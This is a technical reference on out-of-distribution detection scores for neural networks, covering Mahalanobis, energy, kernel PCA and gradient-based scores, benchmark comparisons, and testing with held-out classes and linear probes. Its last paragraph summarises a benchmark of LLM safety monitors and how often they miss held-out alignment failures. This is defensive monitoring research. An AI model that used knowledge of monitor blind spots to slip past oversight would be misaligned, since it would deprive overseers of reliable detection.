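The choice depends mainly on which unseen inputs matter and whether a second network can run alongside the first. The figures below are FPR@95 from the two single-domain studies. The last row comes from a different set of collections, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

| Situation | Choice | Near | Far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The main risk is the wrong kind of image, such as an X-ray sent to a slide classifier | Freeze | about 80% | about 1% |
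| The main risk is a new class within the domain | Fine-tune | about 60% | 16% to 39%, depending on the score |
| Both risks matter and two networks can run | Keep two spaces, with the frozen one as a filter | 60% to 72% | 3% to 12% |
| Both risks matter but only one network can run | Fine-tune with a frozen teacher | 59% to 68% | 14% to 23% |

Freezing the pretrained network is a poor choice if it can't represent what the known labels depend on, because the classifier will then suffer as well. A quick check is to train a simple classifier on the frozen features and compare its accuracy with the fine-tuned network's. If the known classes are very varied, a domain filter has no compact region to enclose, as happened with the rocks, and a single fine-tuned network is the more sensible starting point.

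## Choosing a detection score

Changing only the score can matter as much as changing the training. On the fine-tuned ResNet-50 of the previous section, replacing the softmax score with the Mahalanobis score more than halved FPR@95 on far classes. But no score can distinguish two inputs if everything it uses is the same for both. If f maps a dog and a cat to the same vector z = f(x), no score computed from z or the logits can distinguish them, because the last layer computes the logits from z.

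All formulas below give higher values to more unusual inputs, so some have the opposite sign from the published version.

### Distances to the training data

The Mahalanobis score measures distance in units of the known classes' own spread. To set it up, compute the mean μ_c of each known class, subtract it from that class's training vectors, and compute the covariance matrix Σ of everything left over. A new vector z then scores

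min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Suppose a known class is centred at the origin, with variance 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The point (0, 0.5) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.5²/0.01 = 25, and the point (2, 0) has 2²/1 = 4. By Euclidean distance, (2, 0) is the farther point, at 2 compared with 0.5. If the class is Gaussian, about 14% of its members have a squared Mahalanobis distance above 4, but only about four in a million have one above 25.

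This rescaling can undo some of the damage from training. In the earlier example with ℓ₂ = 30, the unseen class ended up only 0.1 from a known one. Suppose the known inputs vary in the second coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.3. Dividing by 30 reduces this to 0.01, so the unseen class is ten standard deviations away and easy to detect.

The score is weak at detecting an unseen class that differs from the known classes only in directions where they vary a lot. It also depends on estimating the small variances well. With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, and even with more, inverting it magnifies errors in the small variances. On ImageNet, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) lists an average FPR@95 of 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance, against 58.4% for the energy score described below. Two variants address this. Relative Mahalanobis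 distance subtracts the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training data, and Mahalanobis++ first scales every feature vector to length 1.

The nearest-neighbour score does not assume that a class has a particular shape. It stores all the training vectors, scales them and the new vector to length 1, and returns the distance to the k-th closest. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example. Without the scaling, the score would again rank the two points above in the same order as Mahalanobis distance does. Given 1,000 training examples, the closest one typically lies about 0.03 from (2, 0) and about 0.25 from (0, 0.5). In hundreds of dimensions, however, the examples are too sparse to show the shape of a class this well. The scaling also discards the length of the vector, so the score misses an unseen class that differs from a known one only in length.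 Even so, Fang and colleagues point out that detection gets notably worse without scaling.

Gaussian process variance also rises with distance from the training examples, but with the squared exponential kernel it levels off at the prior variance, so it can't rank distant inputs by distance. A detector only has to flag them, though.

### Scores from the logits

The softmax score is one minus the largest predicted probability. The energy score is

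−log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is the logit of class i. They disagree about what counts as unusual, as these three sets of logits show.

| Logits | Softmax score | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.0001 | −10.0 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.50 | −5.7 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.21 | −2.2 |

The softmax score is highest when the top two logits are nearly equal. Adding the same number to every logit leaves it unchanged, so it does not reflect their overall level. The energy score is highest when all the logits are low, which fits the familiarity hypothesis that new objects lack familiar features. The maximum logit score, which is the negative of the largest logit, behaves much like the energy score.

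None of these scores can respond to a change in z that is orthogonal to the last layer's weight vectors.

This example compares the scores using two known classes, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Both have variance 1 along z₁ and 0.01 along z₂. The best linear classifier has logits 3z₁ and −3z₁. An unseen input can land in four kinds of place. The nearest-neighbour distance (here without scaling to length 1) and the Gaussian process use one training example per class, at the class centre. The Gaussian process has a length-scale of 1 and s² = 0.01.

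| Score | On a known class (3, 0) | Between classes (0, 0) | Beyond a class (9, 0) | In a new direction (3, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 9 | 36 | 100 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Gaussian process variance | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Softmax score | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Energy score | −9.0 | −0.7 | −27.0 | −9.0 |

Every score rates the input at (3, 0) as typical of the known class. The logit scores flag the input between the classes but miss the one in a new direction. The energy score also rates the input at (9, 0) as more familiar than the centre of a class. Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 would create the same problem for nearest neighbours, because (9, 0) and (3, 0) point the same way.

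With one example per class, neither the nearest-neighbour distance nor the Gaussian process distinguishes (3, 1) from (4, 0), which is an ordinary member of the class. More training examples along the first axis would fix this.

### Reconstruction error and the choice of kernel

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training vectors vary most. Keep the first q of them as the columns of a matrix U, and let μ be the mean of the training vectors. The reconstruction error is

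e(z) = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(z − μ)‖,

the length of the part of z that those directions cannot reproduce. With q = 1, the four inputs in the table score 0, 0, 0 and 1. The error therefore detects the new direction that the logit scores miss, and misses the input between the classes that they flag. ViM, a score that turns up in several of the comparisons below, combines the two by treating the reconstruction error as the logit of an extra class.

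On real features, the PCA error alone detects unseen classes poorly. Fang and colleagues suggest that no flat subspace separates the features of known classes from those of unseen ones, and that a kernel might supply a curved one that does. Kernel PCA applies PCA to Φ(z) instead of z. With the standard Gaussian kernel, it performed very poorly on raw features.

A follow-up by Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), also titled *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attributes much of the difficulty to the lengths of the feature vectors, which differ between known and unseen inputs. PCA subtracts the mean of the known features from every vector. If the unseen vectors are longer or shorter than the known ones, this leaves them off-centre, and their projections become misleading. The paper makes this argument for ordinary PCA, but unequal lengths also distort a Gaussian kernel. With a length-scale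 of 1, two feature vectors 10 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.22 if both have length 10, but only about one in a million if both have length 30, so no single length-scale suits both pairs.

Fang and colleagues took their replacement from the nearest-neighbour score, which works much better on vectors of length 1. Scaling z to z/‖z‖ is the feature map of the cosine kernel, whose value is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Applying a Gaussian kernel to the scaled vectors gives the cosine-Gaussian kernel,

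k(z, z') = exp(−γ ‖z/‖z‖ − z'/‖z'‖‖²) = exp(−2γ(1 − cos θ)),

where θ is the angle between them and γ sets the length-scale. The detector works as follows.

1. Scale each training vector to length 1.
2. Map it to M random cosine features, as SNGP does, so that inner products approximate the Gaussian kernel. The ImageNet experiments used M = 4,096.
3. Run PCA on the mapped vectors and keep the first q directions.
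4. Map each new input in the same way and return its reconstruction error.

Unlike SNGP's variance, reconstruction error does not shrink as the training set grows, because it depends on the directions in which the training data vary, and extra examples from the same classes hardly change those directions.

Fang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet on photographs of plants, two collections of scenes, and textures. The table gives the average share of unseen images accepted as known.

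| Score | Standard training | Supervised contrastive training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 67.0% | 51.2% |
| Energy | 58.4% | 40.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 54.0% | 38.5% |
| Kernel PCA, cosine | 58.4% | 35.5% |
| Kernel PCA, cosine-Gaussian | 48.6% | 32.1% |

Results vary widely around the average. After standard training, the cosine-Gaussian score accepted 9.0% of the textures but 72.8% of the images in one scene collection, where the energy score accepted fewer (64.9%). After contrastive training, the energy score was slightly ahead on two of the four test sets according to the paper's table, although the paper says that both of its kernels beat the other methods on all four.

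Combining scores helped more than the choice of kernel. After standard training, the energy and cosine-Gaussian scores together accepted 32.7%, far less than either did alone. Replacing energy with ReAct lowered this to 17.7%, but ordinary PCA combined with ReAct was nearly as low, at 18.7%.

Kernel PCA is also much faster and needs much less storage. Searching 1.28 million stored vectors took about 16 milliseconds per image and 20 gigabytes of storage, while the cosine-Gaussian score took 0.09 milliseconds and 29 megabytes. The main drawback is that Fang and colleagues chose the kernel by hand and tuned its settings carefully.

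Their follow-up replaces the random features with similarities to selected training examples, called landmarks. It picks the examples on which the classifier is least confident, because these tend to lie at the edges of the known classes. If the landmarks cover these edges poorly, some known inputs there have large errors, and the threshold has to be raised to accept them. Better coverage permits a lower threshold, which should let fewer unseen inputs through.

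### Mapping each known class to a single point

In 2013, before learned features became standard, Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues, in *Kernel Null Space Methods for Novelty Detection*, took the opposite approach to reconstruction error. They looked for directions in which the known classes do not vary at all. Let S_w be the scatter of the training vectors around their class means and S_b the scatter of the class means. A null direction φ satisfies

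φᵀS_wφ = 0 and φᵀS_bφ > 0,

so every training example of a class has the same coordinate along φ, while the coordinates of different classes can differ.

Such directions exist whenever the N training vectors are linearly independent, because a linear function can then take any chosen values on those vectors, including one value per class. C known classes give C − 1 null directions. Raw features may have too few dimensions for the vectors to be linearly independent, but the feature space of a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many.

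In the space of null directions, all training examples of a known class map to a single point. The method projects a new input into this space and returns its distance to the nearest class point. A new example from a known class won't land exactly on its class point, because the projection fits only the training examples perfectly.

For an unseen input, each coordinate is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. With a Gaussian kernel, an input unlike all of them has similarities near zero and lands near the origin. If there are two known classes with one example each, and those examples have a similarity near zero, the class points lie at about 0.71 and −0.71. The unfamiliar input then scores about 0.71, its distance from either class point. Bodesheim and colleagues allow any threshold up to the distance between the class points, here about 1.41, but a threshold above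 0.71 would accept an input unlike anything in the training data.

An unseen input can also land on a class point by coincidence, if its similarities add up to the right C − 1 numbers. The paper's claim that the method separates the known classes from every unknown class is therefore too strong.

The null space method beat its rivals at the time. With five known classes from Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, its median AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.656 for Gaussian process variance computed separately for each class and 0.639 for a support vector machine. On ImageNet with ten known classes, its AUROC fell to 0.660, still higher than the other two. All three methods used hand-designed image features.

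The null space method may add less to a network that shows neural collapse, because such a network already maps each known class almost to a point. Training the exact version of the method also takes time proportional to N³, which rules it out for millions of images.

### Gradients and the neural tangent kernel

The scores so far use the features or logits at the end of the network. If the last layer has lost a difference, an earlier one may still carry it, and gradients are one way to get at it. Write J(x) for the derivative of the network's output with respect to all its weights. The neural tangent kernel is

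k(x, x') = J(x) J(x')ᵀ,

which treats two inputs as similar if a small change to the weights would affect their outputs in similar ways.

The example with ℓ₂ = 30 shows what this can add. There, f multiplies x by a matrix W that leaves x₁ alone and divides x₂ by 30. Let the output be wᵀWx, with a weight vector w of length 1. The derivative with respect to w is Wx, the feature vector, and the derivative with respect to W is wxᵀ, which contains the original input. The squared distance under the tangent kernel is therefore

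‖Wx − Wx'‖² + ‖x − x'‖².

For the unseen input (1, 3) and the known one (1, 0), the features contribute 0.01 and the inputs contribute 9. The tangent kernel recovers the difference by measuring distance between raw inputs, which for images brings back the problems of comparing pixels.

Not every gradient score looks this far back. GradNorm uses only the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights, for a loss that compares the predicted probabilities p with equal probabilities for all C classes. For class j that gradient is (pⱼ − 1/C)z, and its absolute values sum to

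Σᵢ|zᵢ| · Σⱼ|pⱼ − 1/C|.

Known inputs tend to have larger gradients, so the detection score is the negative of this product. The score depends only on the feature vector and the probabilities.

Whether the earlier layers help in practice is the subject of Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (the first author is a different Wilson from the one behind deep kernel learning). They built Gaussian processes on trained networks, one version with the full tangent kernel and the other with the inner product of the last-layer features. For that simpler kernel, the variance of the output works out as

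s² zᵀ(ZᵀZ + s²I)⁻¹z,

where the rows of Z are the training vectors. This is a Mahalanobis-like distance from the origin. Halving the length of z divides it by four, which is a disadvantage if unseen classes have shorter feature vectors.

The detection tests used the spread of the predicted probabilities as the score. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect CIFAR-100 images and vice versa, an ImageNet network had to detect plants, and a network trained on pictures of clothing had to detect handwritten digits. The full-kernel and last-layer versions differed very little, and neither was consistently better. Ensembles of separately trained networks did best where it was feasible to run them. On a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the researchers tested whether uncertainty separated right from wrong predictions. The full kernel reached an AUROC of 0.842 and the last layer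 0.823, a difference within the noise, but the full kernel took ten times as long.

Wilson and colleagues also compare the marginal likelihoods of the two kernels mathematically for networks with random weights. The full kernel has an advantage only when the number of training examples far exceeds the network's width, and this advantage disappeared in their experiments with trained networks. They conclude that uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

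That conclusion is too strong for unseen classes. The marginal likelihood does not depend on where a new class lands, and the detection tests average over many classes. If a few of those classes had collapsed onto known ones and only the tangent kernel could detect them, the averages would barely change. The results do support starting with the last layer, since the full kernel takes much more computation and brings no general gain.

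*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), uses second derivatives instead. On CIFAR-10, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights was 203 for known images, 1,228 for near unseen ones and 3,417 for far ones. Measuring this for every input would take too long, so their score, FOLD, uses the curvature with respect to the features,

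Σᵢ pᵢ‖wᵢ‖² − ‖Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ‖²,

where wᵢ is the last layer's weight vector for class i. It is large when the predicted probability is divided among classes with very different weight vectors. Like GradNorm, FOLD uses only the last layer.

Before computing the probabilities, FOLD divides z by ‖z‖^α, where α = 0 keeps the length and α = 1 removes it. Removing the length completely worked well on CIFAR-10, but on a 200-class subset of ImageNet it lowered the AUROC to 0.622, compared with 0.887 for partial scaling. Scaling to length 1 works well for the nearest-neighbour and kernel PCA scores on ImageNet, but it can make a score based on probabilities much worse.

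### Benchmark figures as of June 2026

Park and colleagues compared FOLD with older scores on the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives each score's AUROC averaged over all test sets, both near and far. The figures for the older scores come from the 2023 OpenOOD paper, so only the FOLD row is new.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.874 | 0.816 |
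| Energy | 0.900 | 0.802 | 0.875 | 0.840 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.879 | 0.658 | 0.696 | 0.667 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.914 | 0.820 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.826 |
| ViM | 0.919 | 0.795 | 0.862 | 0.844 |
| ReAct | 0.893 | 0.805 | 0.881 | 0.872 |
| FOLD | 0.925 | 0.819 | 0.887 | 0.857 |

All the scores except plain Mahalanobis distance are within about 0.06 of one another in every column. FOLD has the highest average, 0.872, but that figure depends on a good choice of α. When Park and colleagues set α automatically from known-class data, FOLD's average fell to 0.862, the same as for nearest neighbours.

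### Which family does best where

Averages like these hide how strongly a score's performance depends on the network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned from pretrained weights. It groups the unseen image collections into near, mid and far by their distance from the known images in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. For each setting, it lists the scores that a statistical test can't distinguish from the best one.

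| Task | VGG-13, trained from scratch | ViT, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near unseen classes | Energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | No clear family, with PCA error, ViM, maximum logit and Mahalanobis++ all appearing |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |
| Wrong predictions on known classes | Softmax-type scores | Softmax-type scores |

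CTM uses the cosine between the feature vector and the closest class mean. fDBD uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, and NNGuide weights the energy score by similarity to nearby training examples. The residual score is a form of reconstruction error. pNML measures how far the prediction could shift if one added the input to the training data under each label in turn.

The researchers relate the pattern to neural collapse. In VGG-13 the class means and the last layer's weights almost coincide, with a mismatch of 0.03 to 0.13, while in the ViT the mismatch is 0.85 to 1.27. When collapse is strong, the class means and weights describe the known classes well, so scores built on them do well. When it is weak, the features keep more variation from pretraining, which provides more signal for scores that measure what lies outside the main known-class directions. But the two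 networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

The training method mattered less than the network. Three ways of training VGG-13 gave the same broad progression from near to far classes. One exception was that Deep Gamblers, which lets the classifier abstain for a penalty, put Mahalanobis distance and the residual score in the top group for far classes. The comparison doesn't cover supervised contrastive training. In the ImageNet results of Fang and colleagues, that method improved every score in the table, and the cosine-Gaussian kernel remained the best.

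The best score also depends on dataset size. Scaling feature vectors to length 1 improved Mahalanobis distance in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons, but rarely enough to put it in the top group. But on ImageNet, the scaled version, Mahalanobis++, was the best score in 34% of cases, more than any other score, while the unscaled version was best in 6%.

All the unseen images came from six collections of scenes, textures and house numbers, and the near group contains the closest of those. It does not test new breeds or species alongside known ones, so the success of energy and maximum logit on near classes may not carry over to a fine-grained problem. In the single-domain experiments of the previous section, Mahalanobis distance was slightly better than softmax on near classes.

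The study also tries to recommend scores for a new network from eight measurements of its neural collapse, without any examples from unseen classes. A model fitted on VGG-13 networks gave each ResNet-18 a shortlist of about eight scores. The best score on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between CTM, the strongest single choice, and the best available score. This overstates the practical benefit, because a builder without unseen examples doesn't know which of the eight is best. The best score on a random shortlist of the same length closed 30% to 61% of the gap. For ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViTs, the recommendations did about as well as random shortlists.

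Energy and CTM are reasonable first candidates for a convolutional network trained from scratch, as are kernel PCA error and ViM for a fine-tuned transformer. Nearest neighbours are a good baseline for both, because they came close to the top in three of the four benchmark columns and need little tuning. The builder can then choose between the candidates by testing them on classes held out from their own data.

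Using both a logit score and reconstruction error may be better than choosing one, since they respond to different movements in feature space. The simplest way to combine them is to flag an input when either score exceeds its threshold. If each threshold flags 2.5% of known-class inputs, the combination flags at most 5% of them, and it catches every unseen-class input that either score would catch alone at those thresholds.

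## Testing the feature space with held-out classes

A builder can make a known class unseen by leaving it out when training the network. The builder still has labelled images of that class, so they can measure how often the detector flags those images and whether f maps them to the same region as one of the remaining classes.

### Running the test

1. Choose the classes to hold out. Include near classes that look high-risk under the procedure for guessing where unseen classes land, and a few far ones.
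2. Delete every example of these classes from the training data, the validation data and the data that the detection score uses as its reference.
3. Train the feature map on the remaining classes with the settings planned for the final system, ideally with several random seeds.
4. Fit the score and set the threshold on known classes alone.
5. Score fresh images of the known classes and all images of the held-out ones. Compute the AUROC and the detection rate separately for each held-out class.
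6. If there is enough compute, repeat with other classes held out.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the supposedly unseen class, and got an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The network had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them, so it scored new memos as more familiar than new documents from other classes. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. On the same documents, AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.937 for the Mahalanobis score and from 0.634 to 0.924 for nearest neighbours.

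Holding out a class requires retraining the network without it, as well as deleting it from the reference data. A network trained on labelled memos has learned to separate them from other documents, and it gets no such training for a truly unseen class.

The held-out classes should also differ from the remaining ones about as much as real unseen classes will. If a builder removes one of fifty dog breeds, the other 49 still train the network to tell breeds apart, so the test is fair if the unseen classes will also be dog breeds. To test the network on an unfamiliar kind of animal, the builder should remove all fifty breeds.

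Pooling the results across held-out classes can hide a near-complete failure on one of them. Suppose there are ten held-out classes with 100 images each, and the detector catches 95% of the images in nine of them but only 5% in the tenth. The pooled detection rate is still 86%. Li and colleagues found a real case in Textures, a collection of 47 kinds of surface pattern. With an ImageNet classifier, all the logit scores they tried were close to chance on the class "striped". On Textures as a whole, the softmax score of a ResNet-50 accepted 66% of the images as known, which is poor but clearly better than the 95% expected by chance.

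### Telling a lost class from a missed one

When the detector misses a held-out class, a linear probe helps explain why. The probe is a linear classifier trained on the feature vectors, with f frozen, to separate "known" from "held-out" examples. Unlike the detector, it is trained on held-out examples. If the detector's AUROC is 0.60 and the probe's is 0.95, f has preserved the difference between the two groups, but the detector's score doesn't capture it. If both are near 0.60, f has probably lost most of that difference.

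The probe must be tested on images it was not trained on, because with 512 features and only 300 images, a linear classifier can usually separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) uses five-fold cross-validation, in which a probe trained on four-fifths of the examples scores the remaining fifth, once for each fifth. It then repeats the whole procedure for each of 100 random shuffles of the labels. If the real AUROC beats all 100 shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

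Their benchmark tests networks that predict material properties, with certain chemical compositions or crystal structures left out of training. Averaged over 264 combinations of task, network and left-out group, the 15 detectors had AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.531. The linear probe averaged only 0.543 and exceeded 0.55 in just 16% of the combinations, so a better score would probably not have helped in most cases.

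Yu and colleagues call a failure an encoder bottleneck if the probe's AUROC is below 0.55, and a method bottleneck if it is at least 0.55 and beats the average detector's by at least 0.05. These cutoffs are fragile, since both tasks labeled as method bottlenecks lost that label when they compared the probe with the best detector instead of the average one. Reporting the probe's and the detector's AUROCs is safer than reporting a label.

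| Linear probe | Detector | Likely explanation | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | The map separates the class and the score reflects it | None for this class |
| High | Low | The score misses a difference that the map has kept | Try other scores, then train the map to enlarge the difference |
| Low | Low | The map has lost the class, or the difference is not linear | Try a non-linear probe, then change the training |
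| Low | High | The difference is not linear, but the score captures it | None for this class |

A near-perfect probe and a poor detector can also point to the leak that Balachandran found. The probe easily separates a class that was used in training, while a detector with that class in its reference data treats it as familiar. Balachandran proposes suspecting a leak when the probe scores close to 1 and the best detector scores below 0.65. In a controlled test, this rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean settings. It also flagged a clean but difficult benchmark pair, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unseen data, so a flag is a reason to check the data but doesn't prove a leak.

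### Why a good probe does not guarantee a good detector

The probe learns the direction in which the held-out class differs, but a detector has to check every direction. In a simple example, the features of one known class are, after rescaling, independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the unseen class has the same spread but lies four standard deviations away in one direction. A linear probe with plenty of data reaches an AUROC of 0.998. The Mahalanobis score sums the squared deviations in all the directions it uses, so its AUROC depends on how many there are.

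| Directions used, including the right one | AUROC of the Mahalanobis score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 32 | 0.88 |
| 128 | 0.75 |
| 512 | 0.64 |

The unseen class adds 16 to the average squared distance in every row. With 512 directions, however, the squared distance of a known input averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so an increase of 16 is hard to detect.

Balachandran measured a similar gap on real data. Across 19 settings without a leak, linear probes had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without access to the unseen class matched them. (These probes used a description of how the features change when parts of the network are switched off, rather than the features themselves.)

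### What the probe found in ImageNet networks

Li and colleagues used probes to divide the error of the Mahalanobis score into parts. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, namely ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the vision transformers ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. The unseen images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the thousand ImageNet classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). For each network and collection, they trained a linear probe, which they call the oracle, and tested it on features it had not been trained on.

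They counted one minus the probe's AUROC as the error from indistinguishable features. To measure the error from irrelevant features, they ran principal component analysis on the known and unseen features together, kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC, and computed the Mahalanobis score from those alone. The gain in AUROC over the ordinary Mahalanobis score is the error from irrelevant features. For example, if the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, the ordinary score 0.75 and the score on selected components 0.87, then 0.05 of the error would come from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant ones and 0.08 from neither.

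Selecting components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the probe. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only known-class data, improved the results for these transformers on ImageNet-OOD little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

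A builder can't make this selection in advance, because it uses the unseen images. Components selected with one set of unseen images may not suit others. When Li and colleagues used ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD to select 32 components for ViT-S/16, the components improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist markedly worse.

Another of their experiments suggests that estimating the known classes' spread more accurately can make detection worse. On ResNet-50 features, they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary Euclidean distance. Detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved as they did this, even though the fit to the known data steadily worsened. In the length-scale example, rescaling by the covariance helped detect an unseen class that differed in a low-variance direction.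 Here it seems to have amplified many low-variance directions unrelated to the unseen images.

Larger networks lose less information, but the improvement is slow. Even in ViT-G/14, the largest DINOv2 model, indistinguishable features still accounted for over 5 percentage points of error on ImageNet-OOD, and irrelevant features accounted for much of the rest.

The dogs from the start of this reference come from a smaller experiment in the same paper. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It classified these three with 95% accuracy, but the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score on dogs was 0.537, barely above chance. They blame the features, because the dogs overlapped with the cats. But they saw this overlap in a plot of only two of the 512 principal components and give no probe result for this network. The other components may still separate dogs from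 cats, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the feature map and how much from the score.

### What a linear probe can't rule out

A linear probe can miss a difference that a non-linear detector would find, so Li and colleagues make too strong a claim when they describe the error from indistinguishable features as irreducible for any method that uses the features.

The two known classes of the previous section are centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). If the unseen inputs are at (0, 0), half of the known inputs lie on each side of them along any direction, so a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. The unseen inputs have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9, which only about 1% of the known inputs exceed, so the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of about 0.99.

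A small neural network as a second probe catches many such cases. Yu and colleagues ran one alongside the linear probe, and its average was almost the same, 0.542 compared with 0.543. They note that the probe results bound only what a linear classifier or a network of that kind can extract, not all the information in the features. A low result from both is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that f has lost the class.

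### Comparing distances before and after the network

Another way to find out whether f is at fault is to check how far the held-out inputs were from the training data before f moved them. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, do this for a network that predicts a number and gives an interval around it. The width of the interval depends on

v(x) = h²(x) + φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x),

where h² is the estimated noise and φ(x) is the feature vector. The second term is the uncertainty in the last layer's weights, and it has the same form as SNGP's variance.

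The experiment uses two kinds of unfamiliar input, built from synthetic data with ten dimensions. Feature-visible inputs are far from the training data both before and after passing through the network, while feature-collapsed inputs start far away but end up close. The table gives averages over 30 runs. Distances are to the 20 nearest training examples, and the intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time.

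| | Familiar | Feature-visible | Feature-collapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance before the network | 2.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Distance after the network | 3.2 | 33.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of v(x) from the last-layer term | 5% | 72% | 18% |
| Interval width, relative to intervals without that term | 0.98 | 2.51 | 1.04 |
| Intervals that contain the true value | 90% | 39% | 43% |

The feature-collapsed inputs were almost twice as far away as the familiar ones in input space but only about 24% farther in feature space. The network's typical error on them was two and a half times as large, but the last-layer term widened the intervals by only 4%. For the feature-visible inputs, the same term made the intervals two and a half times as wide. These intervals were still too narrow, but the difference between 72% and 5% is clear enough for a detector. The rise from 5% to 18% shows that the collapse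 was incomplete.

The experiment uses synthetic regression data, and Kim and colleagues chose the collapsed inputs to show the effect, so it doesn't indicate how often collapse happens. A builder can apply the same comparison to every held-out class. Pixel distance means little for images, so features from a frozen pretrained network could provide the "before" distance. If a class is far from the known ones in the frozen space and close to them after f, training the map is more promising than changing the score.

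### The case against detectors built on classifiers

Li and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from their results. In *Position*, the version published at ICML in 2025, they argue that classifiers trained only on known classes are the wrong tool for detection. Feature scores measure whether the features are unusual and logit scores measure whether the label is uncertain, but neither is the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

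A classifier can be uncertain about an input from the training distribution and confident about one from an unseen class. ImageNet photographs that contain several labelled objects have uncertain labels, although they are ordinary members of the training distribution. Logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks.

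They also examined the usual remedies:

- Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when the examples in it resembled the later unseen inputs. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as new but not hamsters and mice.
- Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on a set of outside images, improved detection of most new classes. But it cut accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance by over 10%.
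- Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the model's weights. That uncertainty shrinks as known-class data accumulate, although unseen classes don't become any less likely.

Modelling the density of the known data doesn't solve the problem either. In one of their examples, known inputs are numbers drawn from a Gaussian centred at 0, and unseen inputs come from one centred at 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model of the known data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking inputs by their value, with larger numbers counted as more unusual, gives 0.92, but choosing this ranking requires knowing that the unseen inputs lie to the right. If they were centred at −2, the same ranking would give 0.08.

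This example also suggests the best reply to the thesis. The probability that an input is from a new class depends on where new classes lie. A builder who doesn't know where they lie has to rely on a substitute such as distance, whatever the model. The substitute will work for some classes and fail for others, and a test with held-out classes shows which of those classes it detects. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection.

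In a narrower reply, Balachandran agrees that detectors fall well short of what a probe can extract, but points out that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. The AUROC of 0.326, for example, looked like a failure of the method until the test was corrected.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers to flag harmful conversations and kept seven types of failure out of the training data. Their benchmark, MOOD, is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name. They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The classifier alone caught 39% of the held-out failures on average, and adding a Mahalanobis score on its features raised this to 45%. Combining a small classifier with detectors did at least as well as a classifier twenty times its size.

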